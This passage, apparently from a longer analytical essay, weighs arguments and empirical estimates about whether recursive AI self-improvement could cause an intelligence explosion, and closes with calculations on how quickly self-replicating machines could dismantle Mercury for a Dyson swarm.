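The philosopher David Thorstad uses the chip figures in a broader argument against the hypothesis that self-improving AIs will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He points out that this would require very fast growth. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousand-fold increase would take twenty years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousand-fold in just under eighteen months, and goes to infinity at eighteen.

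Thorstad thinks such claims need very strong evidence, because fast growth has often failed to last. World population grew faster than exponentially for part of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 paper projected that it would become infinite by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and the United Nations projected in 2024 that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly.

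Thorstad also argues that ideas would get harder to find for AI researchers too. An AI might remember more than any human scientist, but once somebody has found the easy improvements, the remaining ones are hard for everyone. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad is right that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't make the remaining discoveries easier. But AI could supply far more researchers, so it may still increase how many discoveries they make each year.

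Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Making better hardware involves mining, building factories and supplying large amounts of energy, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physics also limits how small transistors can get, and the smallest are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits are a strong objection to a foom that needs new hardware within weeks. They are a weaker objection to a slower explosion, because a tenfold speedup would still be dramatic and the slow tenth of the process may speed up too.

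Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence rises more slowly than the resources that produce it. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which he expects few readers to accept.

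The objection has the same weakness as Felten's argument about chess, because whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Protein folding also shows how much a change of method can do. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that laboratory methods would have needed about eighty years to match one year of its output, though they add that AlphaFold doesn't fully explain why proteins fold as they do.

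Thorstad replies separately to the hypothesis's leading defenders. Bostrom models the speed of progress as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further gain requires, and gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. For example, engineers who had just copied a human brain into a computer could probably make some quick improvements to the copy. Thorstad agrees, but sees no reason to think these improvements would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns to set in.

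All this places the burden of proof on anyone who predicts growth across many orders of magnitude. It is a much weaker objection to smaller gains, and Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may be no severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. An AI several times better than the best human researchers, running in millions of copies, could still change the world very quickly, and his argument is not mainly about that case.

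### Is designing a mind an intractable problem?

Computational complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems it grows so steeply that a slightly larger case is infeasible to solve, and several writers have argued that this will keep AI close to human level. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern reconstructs their argument. According to this argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are hard in this sense, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than the next best. It therefore gets only slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run.

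The writer Ramez Naam applied the idea to AI design. He concluded that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, since the square root of 2 is about 1.4, which is 70% of 2.

The calculation has a mistake. The team, with an intelligence of 1, has already built an AI with an intelligence of 2, which is a task of difficulty 4. An AI with twice the team's ability should manage a task of difficulty 8, and so design a successor with an intelligence of about 2.8. The next AIs would reach 3.4 and 3.7. Progress would still level off under Naam's assumption, but at 4, four times the intelligence of the entire original team. In a later post, Naam does start from a designer that can double its own intelligence, and he finds that progress usually converges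 in this way.

Gwern objects that even this limit holds only if every AI gets the same amount of computation. An AI that can't design a better successor with one year of computing might do it with ten, and could buy or build more hardware. Gwern also points out that complexity results usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, researchers have found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest.

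Small advantages can also have large effects in competition. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of 3,358, and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882. The program's expected score against him in a single game would be about 94%, and Gwern calculates that it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Machines overtook people at both chess and Go even though both games are hard in the technical sense.

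These examples show that complexity theory sets no limit near the human level, but not that designing better AI will stay easy. A company can accept a route that is 0.05% too long, but nobody knows whether approximate answers work as well in AI research, or how steeply the difficulty of that research rises.

### Brains, motors and physical limits

Our ancestors' brains grew for a couple of million years and then stopped growing. Some sceptics infer that a larger brain no longer brought much benefit, and that AI will meet the same diminishing returns. But whether natural selection favours a larger brain also depends on the drawbacks. The adult brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Biologists disagree about how far the birth canal or the mother's energy supply limits the size of a newborn's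 brain, but a data centre faces neither constraint. A larger brain could still have been useful to a foraging ape, even though its benefits no longer outweighed its drawbacks.

Gwern accepts that neurons have diminishing returns. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a cat has eleven times as many as a mouse, but their abilities don't increase in proportion. Humans have 113 times as many neurons as a cat. Each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, yet this last increase produced a species that drove many others to extinction and went to the moon.

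This example illustrates well that diminishing returns can have very large consequences, but it gives less support to the view that those consequences will come quickly. People with brains like ours lived by hunting and gathering for most of the history of our species. Reaching the moon took language, writing and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

The writer Magnus Vinding argues that many important technologies are already too close to physical limits to become orders of magnitude more efficient. A good electric motor, for example, converts more than 90% of its electricity into motion. Even a far more intelligent designer couldn't improve on that by more than about a tenth, so an explosion in intelligence wouldn't bring equally large gains in everything else.

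AI itself is a counterexample, because machines are still very inefficient learners. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the roughly 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations behind a human lifetime of learning with 10<sup>29</sup> for a future model, 100,000 times as many, though they assume for comparison that the model is only as capable as a person. They think the best possible algorithms would be far more efficient than the brain. A limit on efficiency also wouldn't limit quantity, just as a factory that can't improve its motors can still make a million more of them.

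### Faster growth despite harder ideas

The best evidence against the sceptic's conclusion is the long-run history of the world economy. Over thousands of years people must have used up many of the easiest ideas, but growth sped up. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas.

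The feedback can outweigh a large fishing-out effect. Suppose land accounts for a third of farm output and population always grows until living standards are back at subsistence level. Doubling technology then supports eight times as many people. If λ is 0.75, this larger population produces about 4.8 times as much research. Growth therefore accelerates as long as each doubling of technology makes ideas less than 4.8 times harder to find.

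Kremer found that, for most of the period from one million BC to 1990, the world's population grew faster when it was larger. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the largest of them, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. His theory predicts this order, although the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

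The population data are much weaker than the theory. Estimates for ancient times are largely guesswork, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that we can't use them to distinguish steady acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. We can be more confident that growth is far faster now than it was ten thousand years ago, despite everything people have already discovered, than that it followed any particular curve.

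The loop broke in the twentieth century. As people became richer they had fewer children, so higher output no longer led to a proportionate increase in the number of people looking for ideas. AI could restore the loop without the wait for children to grow up. A richer economy can buy more chips to run more AI researchers, whose discoveries can make the economy richer still.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how much research AI would have to do to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They take β to be 2.4, so each doubling of technology makes further progress about five times harder. They take λ to be 0.75 because parallel researchers get in each other's way, so making progress ten times faster first requires about 21.5 times as much research effort. The number of human researchers has been growing by about 4% a year. At ten times the pace, research effort would have to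 grow by 40% a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. By the end of the decade, research effort would have to be about 600 times its original level.

Their conservative scenario begins when AI already does as much research as all human scientists together, and assumes that the computing power used to train models has stopped growing. Over the next ten years, the computing power for running AI researchers grows 1,000-fold and algorithms become 10,000 times more efficient, so AI research effort grows ten-million-fold. In their model, this produces more than three hundred years of progress in those ten years.

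The gain from algorithms looks high for a conservative scenario. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast only a 1,000-fold gain over the coming decade without a software feedback loop, even with training runs growing 10,000-fold. This matters little, though, because even with no progress in algorithms, a 1,000-fold increase in computing power is more than the 600-fold increase they need.

A more serious doubt is whether thinking can replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across many fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if drug trials took as long as ever. They also expect AIs to design much better experiments and to learn more from existing data. Their reply is plausible for technology as a whole but less convincing for AI research, which could slow down if it ran short of a single input, such as computing power for experiments.

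They also test a less favourable model, in which the speed of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort because more and more researchers are waiting for results. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about thirteen times faster, still above their target of ten. However, effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade. If it grows steadily until then, progress is about seven times faster on average, so the decade contains some seventy years of progress. The model also leaves out the fishing-out effect, and they admit that their case is no longer clear once it is included.

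Diminishing returns are therefore close to universal for a fixed number of researchers working in one field, although the rate varies from 14% per doubling to more than fifty-fold. Concluding from this that AI will progress slowly requires a further assumption about how fast research effort can grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume more severe diminishing returns than the chip industry has ever shown, and still get three centuries of progress in a decade if AI research effort grows fivefold every year.

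## Do returns in AI research diminish fast enough to prevent an explosion?

Some sceptics treat the general pattern of diminishing returns as enough to rule out an explosion. From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* puts the probability of recursive self-improvement at "far less than 0.01%", on the grounds that every field of research in history has reached diminishing returns. But whether an explosion happens depends on how quickly returns diminish in AI research, which the post doesn't measure. If AIs did all the research and the returns parameter r were above 1, the number of AIs would grow faster than the problems got harder. Most published estimates of r are close to 1 and too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below it.

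### Estimating r

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but r can be estimated from two measurable growth rates. In Jones's equation, progress speeds up as research effort grows and slows down as ideas get harder to find. If technology has grown at a steady rate, these two effects must have cancelled out, which happens only when r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. An r of 2 means that technology doubles twice each time research effort doubles.

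For AI, "technology" usually means algorithmic efficiency, which rises when new methods reach the same performance with less computing power. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites both figures, and dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives an r of about 1.2. However, the 95% interval for the halving time is wide, and r would be about 2.2 at 4.5 months and 0.7 at 14.3 months, even before accounting for error in measuring research effort. The two growth rates also cover different years.

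Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) made an early estimate using computer chess, and got 0.83. On that figure, a loop of AIs improving chess software would slow down. Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast several kinds of software improve with how fast research effort grows, and arrived at a range from 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025) and Ho and Whitfill (2025) then made estimates for particular fields of AI. Tadepalli lists these results beside his own:

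| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Four measures combined | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

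The later estimates are higher than the first, but they concern different software, so we shouldn't read the table as a trend. Language models are the most relevant field, and only their central estimate has a range entirely above 1.

The ranges cover only some of the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a narrow definition of the field leaves out neighbouring researchers whose ideas contribute to progress, while a broad one includes people who contribute nothing. If the number of people counted grows at a different rate from the number who contribute, the estimate of r will be wrong. The estimate also depends on whether computing power for experiments counts as research effort. Tadepalli gives an alternative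 growth rate that includes it, which would lower his estimate from 1.07 to 0.8.

The most serious doubt is whether software can keep improving quickly without growth in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older AI designs with and without specific innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training. In an explosion driven by software alone, computing power stays fixed, so improvements that need ever larger training runs would stop producing gains. If only the factor of 2.6 counted, Tadepalli's method would give an r of about 0.1.

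That is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that researchers may have developed methods suited to large training runs because their computing power kept growing. If it had stayed fixed, they might have looked for different improvements. The estimates of r may also be too low. Most of them ignore improvements made after a model's main training, such as further training on particular skills or better software for using tools. They also measure how cheaply a company can train an AI, but the number of AIs it can put to work depends more directly on how cheaply it can run them.

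### Can AI researchers do without more computing power?

A high r matters little if AI researchers can't test their ideas. Testing an idea in AI usually means training a model, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If progress depended on the number of such experiments, compute would be a bottleneck no matter how many researchers were available to design them.

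Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers' pay and companies respond by using 10% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 1. If the elasticity is zero, companies use the two in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels, and additional researchers achieve nothing without additional computing. Between zero and 1, additional researchers help only up to a ceiling, while above 1 there is no ceiling. For example, if labour and computing start out equally important and the elasticity is 0.5, an infinite number of researchers with the same amount of computing would produce only twice as much research.

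Tadepalli reports two estimates of this elasticity for AI research from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which used changes in the relative price of labour and computing. Counting all research computing gave 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means that labour can readily replace computing. Counting only experiments at the scale of the largest models gave −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make an explosion from software alone impossible.

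The two specifications give different results because they count the same purchase of chips differently. If a company's computing power and its largest training runs both grow tenfold, its researchers have ten times as much computing to work with under the first specification, but no more than before under the second, because the company can still run only the same number of full-size experiments. Chan and colleagues note that more efficient algorithms wouldn't remove this bottleneck by themselves, since they improve experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.

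The disagreement therefore depends on whether researchers have to test an idea at nearly full size. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a much larger model, but AI researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones, and AIs might get better at it. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Until somebody collects such evidence, the compute bottleneck is a serious possibility but not an established fact.

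### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

Another weakness of the usual calculation of r is that it treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough mediocre researchers can always replace an excellent one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

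Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AIs can do and some of which only people can do. Better AI lets the same chips do more work on the tasks AIs can already do, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. He calls the first kind of progress efficiency and the second capability, and calculates a separate returns ratio for each.

An explosion needs both ratios to be above 1, because each kind of progress stalls without the other. If AI labour gets cheaper but people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, the speed of their work eventually limits the project. If AIs learn new tasks but don't get cheaper to run, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. The smaller ratio therefore determines whether progress eventually accelerates. This counts against the labour explosion that Ord described, because producing more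 copies of the same AI would not be enough while there were still tasks it could not do.

Tadepalli got the efficiency ratio of 1.07 in the table by averaging four measures of how fast AI becomes more efficient. Half the weight went to the falling price of running freely available models at a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for better hardware. The other three measures, including the small gain that doesn't depend on scale, got a sixth each. The weights matter because the ratio is so close to 1. Equal weights would give about 0.92, and leaving out the scale-independent gain would give about 1.26.

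The capability ratio is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of the tasks in AI research that shows which ones AIs can do. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AIs can complete half the time on METR's tests. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more computing power. He then estimates how much research work consists of long tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the time horizon lets AIs take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives a ratio of 3.45, well above 1.

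That 60% comes from a curve Tadepalli fitted to only fifteen tasks, each of which took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while a real research project can take months. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, unlike much real work. The capability ratio would fall to about 1.4 if he fitted the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, or if progress on automated tasks couldn't compensate at all for slow progress on the others. Both changes together would bring it below 1, to about 0.5.

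Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, and both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the runs. He warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The results depended heavily on efficiency, which had the lower ratio in 80% of the runs. An explosion never happened in the fifth of runs where efficiency grew most slowly, but it happened in 85% of the fifth where efficiency grew fastest. So a large part of the dispute about foom depends on how quickly the cost of running an AI of a given ability falls.

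The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so a compute bottleneck could still prevent an explosion in runs where both ratios exceed 1. It also leaves out the possibility that an AI becomes much better than any person at choosing which ideas to pursue, which would make an explosion more likely. Tadepalli's method would count this improvement only as cheaper labour on a task that AIs could already do.

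### Is AI progress already feeding on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues test whether the feedback is strong enough today, while people still do much of the research, to produce a self-sustaining acceleration. In that case, progress would speed up even if the company added no more researchers or chips. They follow an improvement around the loop. Better algorithms make AIs more capable, more capable AIs add to research effort, and more effort improves the algorithms again. If the resulting improvement is larger than the original one, progress accelerates.

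They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining scores on many tests. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so each doubling of efficiency takes a doubling of effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

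The actual figure appears to be lower than 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff in 2026, they reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no advantage in early 2025, this is a gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

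Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure very likely overestimates the benefit. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Self-reports are also less reliable than experiments, and in a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, AI tools reduced the productivity of experienced programmers. Labour is also only one input to research, so making every researcher four times as productive would speed up research as a whole by less than that.

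But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the gain would have been 19% per point over that stretch, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising.

The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain, which would lower the threshold to about 7% per point. The fourfold survey result would then mean that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. But Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of only 1.5-fold a year for small training runs, which would raise the threshold to about 42%. In a METR note (2026), two of the nine economists describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule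 out a substantial acceleration. That seems right. The calculation is a good way to organise the question, but the existing data don't give a firm answer.

Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their use of AI for AI research is growing rapidly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that AI is already speeding up the company's work, although it cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. AIs were doing about 1% of the company's research and development largely on their own in March 2026, with people overseeing only the broad direction, and 26% by August. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

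All of these figures are self-reported. For the 26%, Anthropic sorted its research into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. As Tadepalli notes, the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings. The figures also measure how much AI the companies use, not how much faster they progress. If AIs did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. It could be faster if people also used AI on the remaining work, but a steep rise in automation doesn't by itself imply a comparable rise in the speed of progress.

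Even if AI research does accelerate, the acceleration may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as making code run faster. If the code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. AI could speed up many such tasks at once and then stall on the parts of research that are harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues also think AIs could improve quickly at AI research while remaining much less useful in the wider economy.

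### Shrinking gains on a test with a maximum score

The opposite conclusion, that AI research has plainly hit diminishing returns, sometimes rests on misread data. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) plots yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi takes this as evidence that returns are diminishing and that improvement won't sustain itself.

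Yearly gains on MMLU had to shrink, whatever was happening to the returns on research, because no score can exceed 100%. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives about 25%, and an AI that started there and gained 16.1 points every year would reach the maximum in less than five years.

Suppose an AI scores 60% on a test and its developers halve its error rate every year. Its next four annual scores would be 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The yearly gain would shrink from 20 points to 2.5, even though the error rate would still be halving each year. To find out whether returns are diminishing, we need a measure with plenty of room for improvement, such as the computing power needed to reach a fixed score or the length of the tasks an AI can complete. We would also need to compare improvement on that measure with the research effort that produced it, and industry-wide spending is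 a poor guide to that effort.

El Louadi's other graph shows a smooth line of past AI progress, which he calculated from the growth in computing power using a standard formula for how performance improves with computing. He compares this line with the sudden jump that a fast takeoff would produce, and argues that the absence of any jump counts against an explosion. But a line calculated this way would be smooth even if AIs had started to improve themselves.

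He is right that rising spending can hide falling productivity, and returns may well be falling. The estimates of r are meant to measure such a fall by dividing growth in efficiency by growth in effort, and for language models they don't show returns falling fast enough to stop the loop.

### How fast would an explosion be?

Chan and colleagues include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They calculate how fast AI would progress once AIs did all AI research, if r stayed at the values that Ho and Whitfill found and nothing else slowed progress. They use averages across three fields of AI, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. The first doubling of training efficiency would take 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, and each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times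 as fast as it is now.

By that point efficiency has doubled nine times, compared with just under four times at the old pace. The explosion has put AI about two years ahead of the old trend, and most of the gains are still to come.

The 17-month figure depends on an odd value of λ, 1.40, at which doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than twice as fast. In Jones's model, λ is at most 1. If r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with λ at 1 and about three years with λ at 0.6. So even if we knew r exactly, we would still be unsure how long an explosion would last. If λ stays at 1.40 but r is 3.2, at the top of the range for language models, the speed-up takes about eight months.

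The calculation omits a possible jump at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's existing chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AIs need no more computing power to run than today's AIs. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. Going from thousands of researchers to millions could speed up research at once, although a compute bottleneck would limit the benefit.

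The time needed to train each new generation of models works against an explosion. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but in Chan and colleagues' calculation the third doubling takes only 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. The loop could keep that pace only if AIs found ways to shorten training, or to improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Both already happen, but nobody knows how far they can go.

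All these timescales begin when AI can do essentially all of the research, and forecasts of that date are even less certain. Chan and colleagues say that some tentative extrapolations have AI completing, by mid-2028, research projects that take people months. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of their co-authors, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters for the chance that effective computing power, which combines chips with algorithmic efficiency, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Clark was predicting what AI will be able to do, while METR's forecasters were predicting a measured acceleration, so both forecasts can be right if automating research speeds it up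 less than AI developers hope.

The measurements therefore neither rule out an intelligence explosion nor show that one is under way. Chan and colleagues think AI's contribution to research is still below the threshold, though probably approaching it. If AIs take over the research and r is somewhat above 1, the central estimates imply an acceleration over one to three years. It would reach foom speed only if the returns are near the top of their range or the initial jump is large. If r is somewhat below 1, software progress would gradually slow down on a fixed stock of chips, but the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Diminishing returns in AI research are thus a fairly good reason to doubt an explosion that takes weeks, but a poor reason to dismiss one that takes a few years.

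## Could anything consume a star system, and how long would it take?

The argument from the observed universe assumes that an unchecked intelligence explosion would end with machines using up a whole star system. If that were physically impossible, an empty sky would be no evidence against intelligence explosions, because even the most extreme one would leave its star intact. A sceptic who relies on this argument therefore has to accept that machines could consume a star system.

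### Life as a replicator

Life on Earth is the only example we have of replicators that have been copying themselves for billions of years. Some bacteria can divide every twenty minutes. An *E. coli* cell weighs about 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> kg, and if its descendants kept doubling at that rate, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Bacteria have existed for more than three billion years without anything like this happening.

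Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, put the total mass of living things at about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kg, less than a billionth of the Earth's mass. Newer estimates are lower. Photosynthesis captures about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> of the 1.75 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight that reach the Earth, less than a tenth of one per cent.

Living things run out of particular ingredients long before they use up the planet's matter. Parts of the open ocean have plenty of light and water but too little iron for plankton to grow faster. Living matter is about 23% carbon by weight, but the rocks of the Earth's crust are only about 0.03% carbon and contain hardly any energy that an organism could use. Organisms also consume one another. By Freitas's figures, each year's new growth equals about a tenth of the mass of everything alive, and over long periods death and decay remove about as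 much.

Replicators can still transform a planet without consuming it. Roughly 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from photosynthesising bacteria began to build up in the air, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation Event. The oxygen was a waste product, and it was probably poisonous to many other microbes. The atmosphere now holds about 10<sup>18</sup> kg of it, which is roughly two hundred times the mass of all living things but less than a millionth of the mass of the Earth. Machines that changed the air this much could kill everyone without affecting the Sun's light.

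Life is a weak guide to what designed machines could do, because evolution keeps only changes that help at each step. Engineers can spend years building a rocket that is useless until it works, and they can carry iron from where it is plentiful to where it is scarce. Until 1957 no organism had put anything into orbit. Life's record does show, however, that fast copying achieves little unless the supply of every necessary ingredient keeps up, and this applies to machines too.

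### The energy scale

Humanity uses about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts of power, and the Sun emits 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 19 trillion times as much. Closing that gap would take only about 44 doublings, which is about 1,350 years if power use grew by 2.3% a year, or 44 years if it doubled every year. Nearly all the growth would come in the last ten doublings, before which we would still be using only about a thousandth of the Sun's output.

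Humanity's current power needs are tiny by comparison. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, calculates that perfectly efficient collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun could meet them with an area of 13,500 square kilometres, equal to a square less than 120 km on a side.

Capturing all the sunlight would take a planet's worth of material. Taking Mercury apart against its own gravity requires about 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules, which the Sun emits in roughly 80 minutes. Humanity would need nearly three billion years to use that much energy at its present rate. The project is therefore feasible only if builders turn the first material they remove into solar collectors and use their power to remove the rest.

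### Dyson's estimate

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1960) wanted to tell astronomers what to look for. He assumed that any civilisation we observed would probably be millions of years old, and so would have had time to expand until it ran short of matter or energy. In a system like ours, he took those limits to be the mass of Jupiter and the Sun's entire energy output.

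Growth of 1% a year produces a trillion-fold increase in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would use as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. The material would cover a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun in a layer two or three metres thick, enough to live in and to hold the necessary machinery. Dyson concluded that we should expect an intelligent species to surround its star within a few thousand years of industrialising.

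His figures show that the time, matter and energy required are roughly compatible. The further claim that we should expect this to happen relies on Malthusian pressure, meaning that a population grows until it has used everything available. People in rich countries have stopped behaving like that. Dyson didn't argue that we would do it. In a 2008 interview cited in Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), he described the sphere as "a little joke".

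Jupiter would also be poor building material, since it is mostly hydrogen and helium. A solid shell is not currently feasible. According to *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (2025), a shell at the Earth's distance would need a material about seven times as strong for its weight as graphene, and even then the shell would tend to buckle. Later designs therefore use a swarm of separate collectors, which orbit independently and can be very thin. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) gives the mass of a layer one millimetre thick at the Earth's distance as 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> kg, which is close to the mass of Mercury.

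### Mercury in 31 years

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked how quickly a future civilisation could build such a swarm out of Mercury. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do under their own control whatever nature already does, and to automate any task they can perform. On this basis, they expected AI and self-replicating machines within the next few millennia.

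In their plan, solar panels on Mercury power mines and launchers. Factories turn the launched rock into mirrors that orbit the Sun and beam energy back to the planet, where it powers more mining. The estimate of how long this takes depends on five further assumptions:

1. The project starts with one square kilometre of panels.
2. A third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors arrives as useful power.
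3. A tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet.
4. It takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in orbit.
5. Half of Mercury is suitable material.

The first square kilometre of collectors receives about nine gigawatts of sunlight, of which 0.3 gigawatts are used to lift material. Each kilogram needs about nine megajoules to escape, so the launchers lift roughly a million tonnes in the first year. If half of this is usable and collectors weigh 3.9 kg per square metre, that is enough for about 130 square kilometres of new collectors, which can't be used until five years later.

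Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of it going in the last four years. The collecting area would have to double about 55 times to grow from one square kilometre to a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, so it would double every seven or eight months. They think the details matter little as long as the feedback works. If every step took ten times as long, the project would still finish in a little over three centuries.

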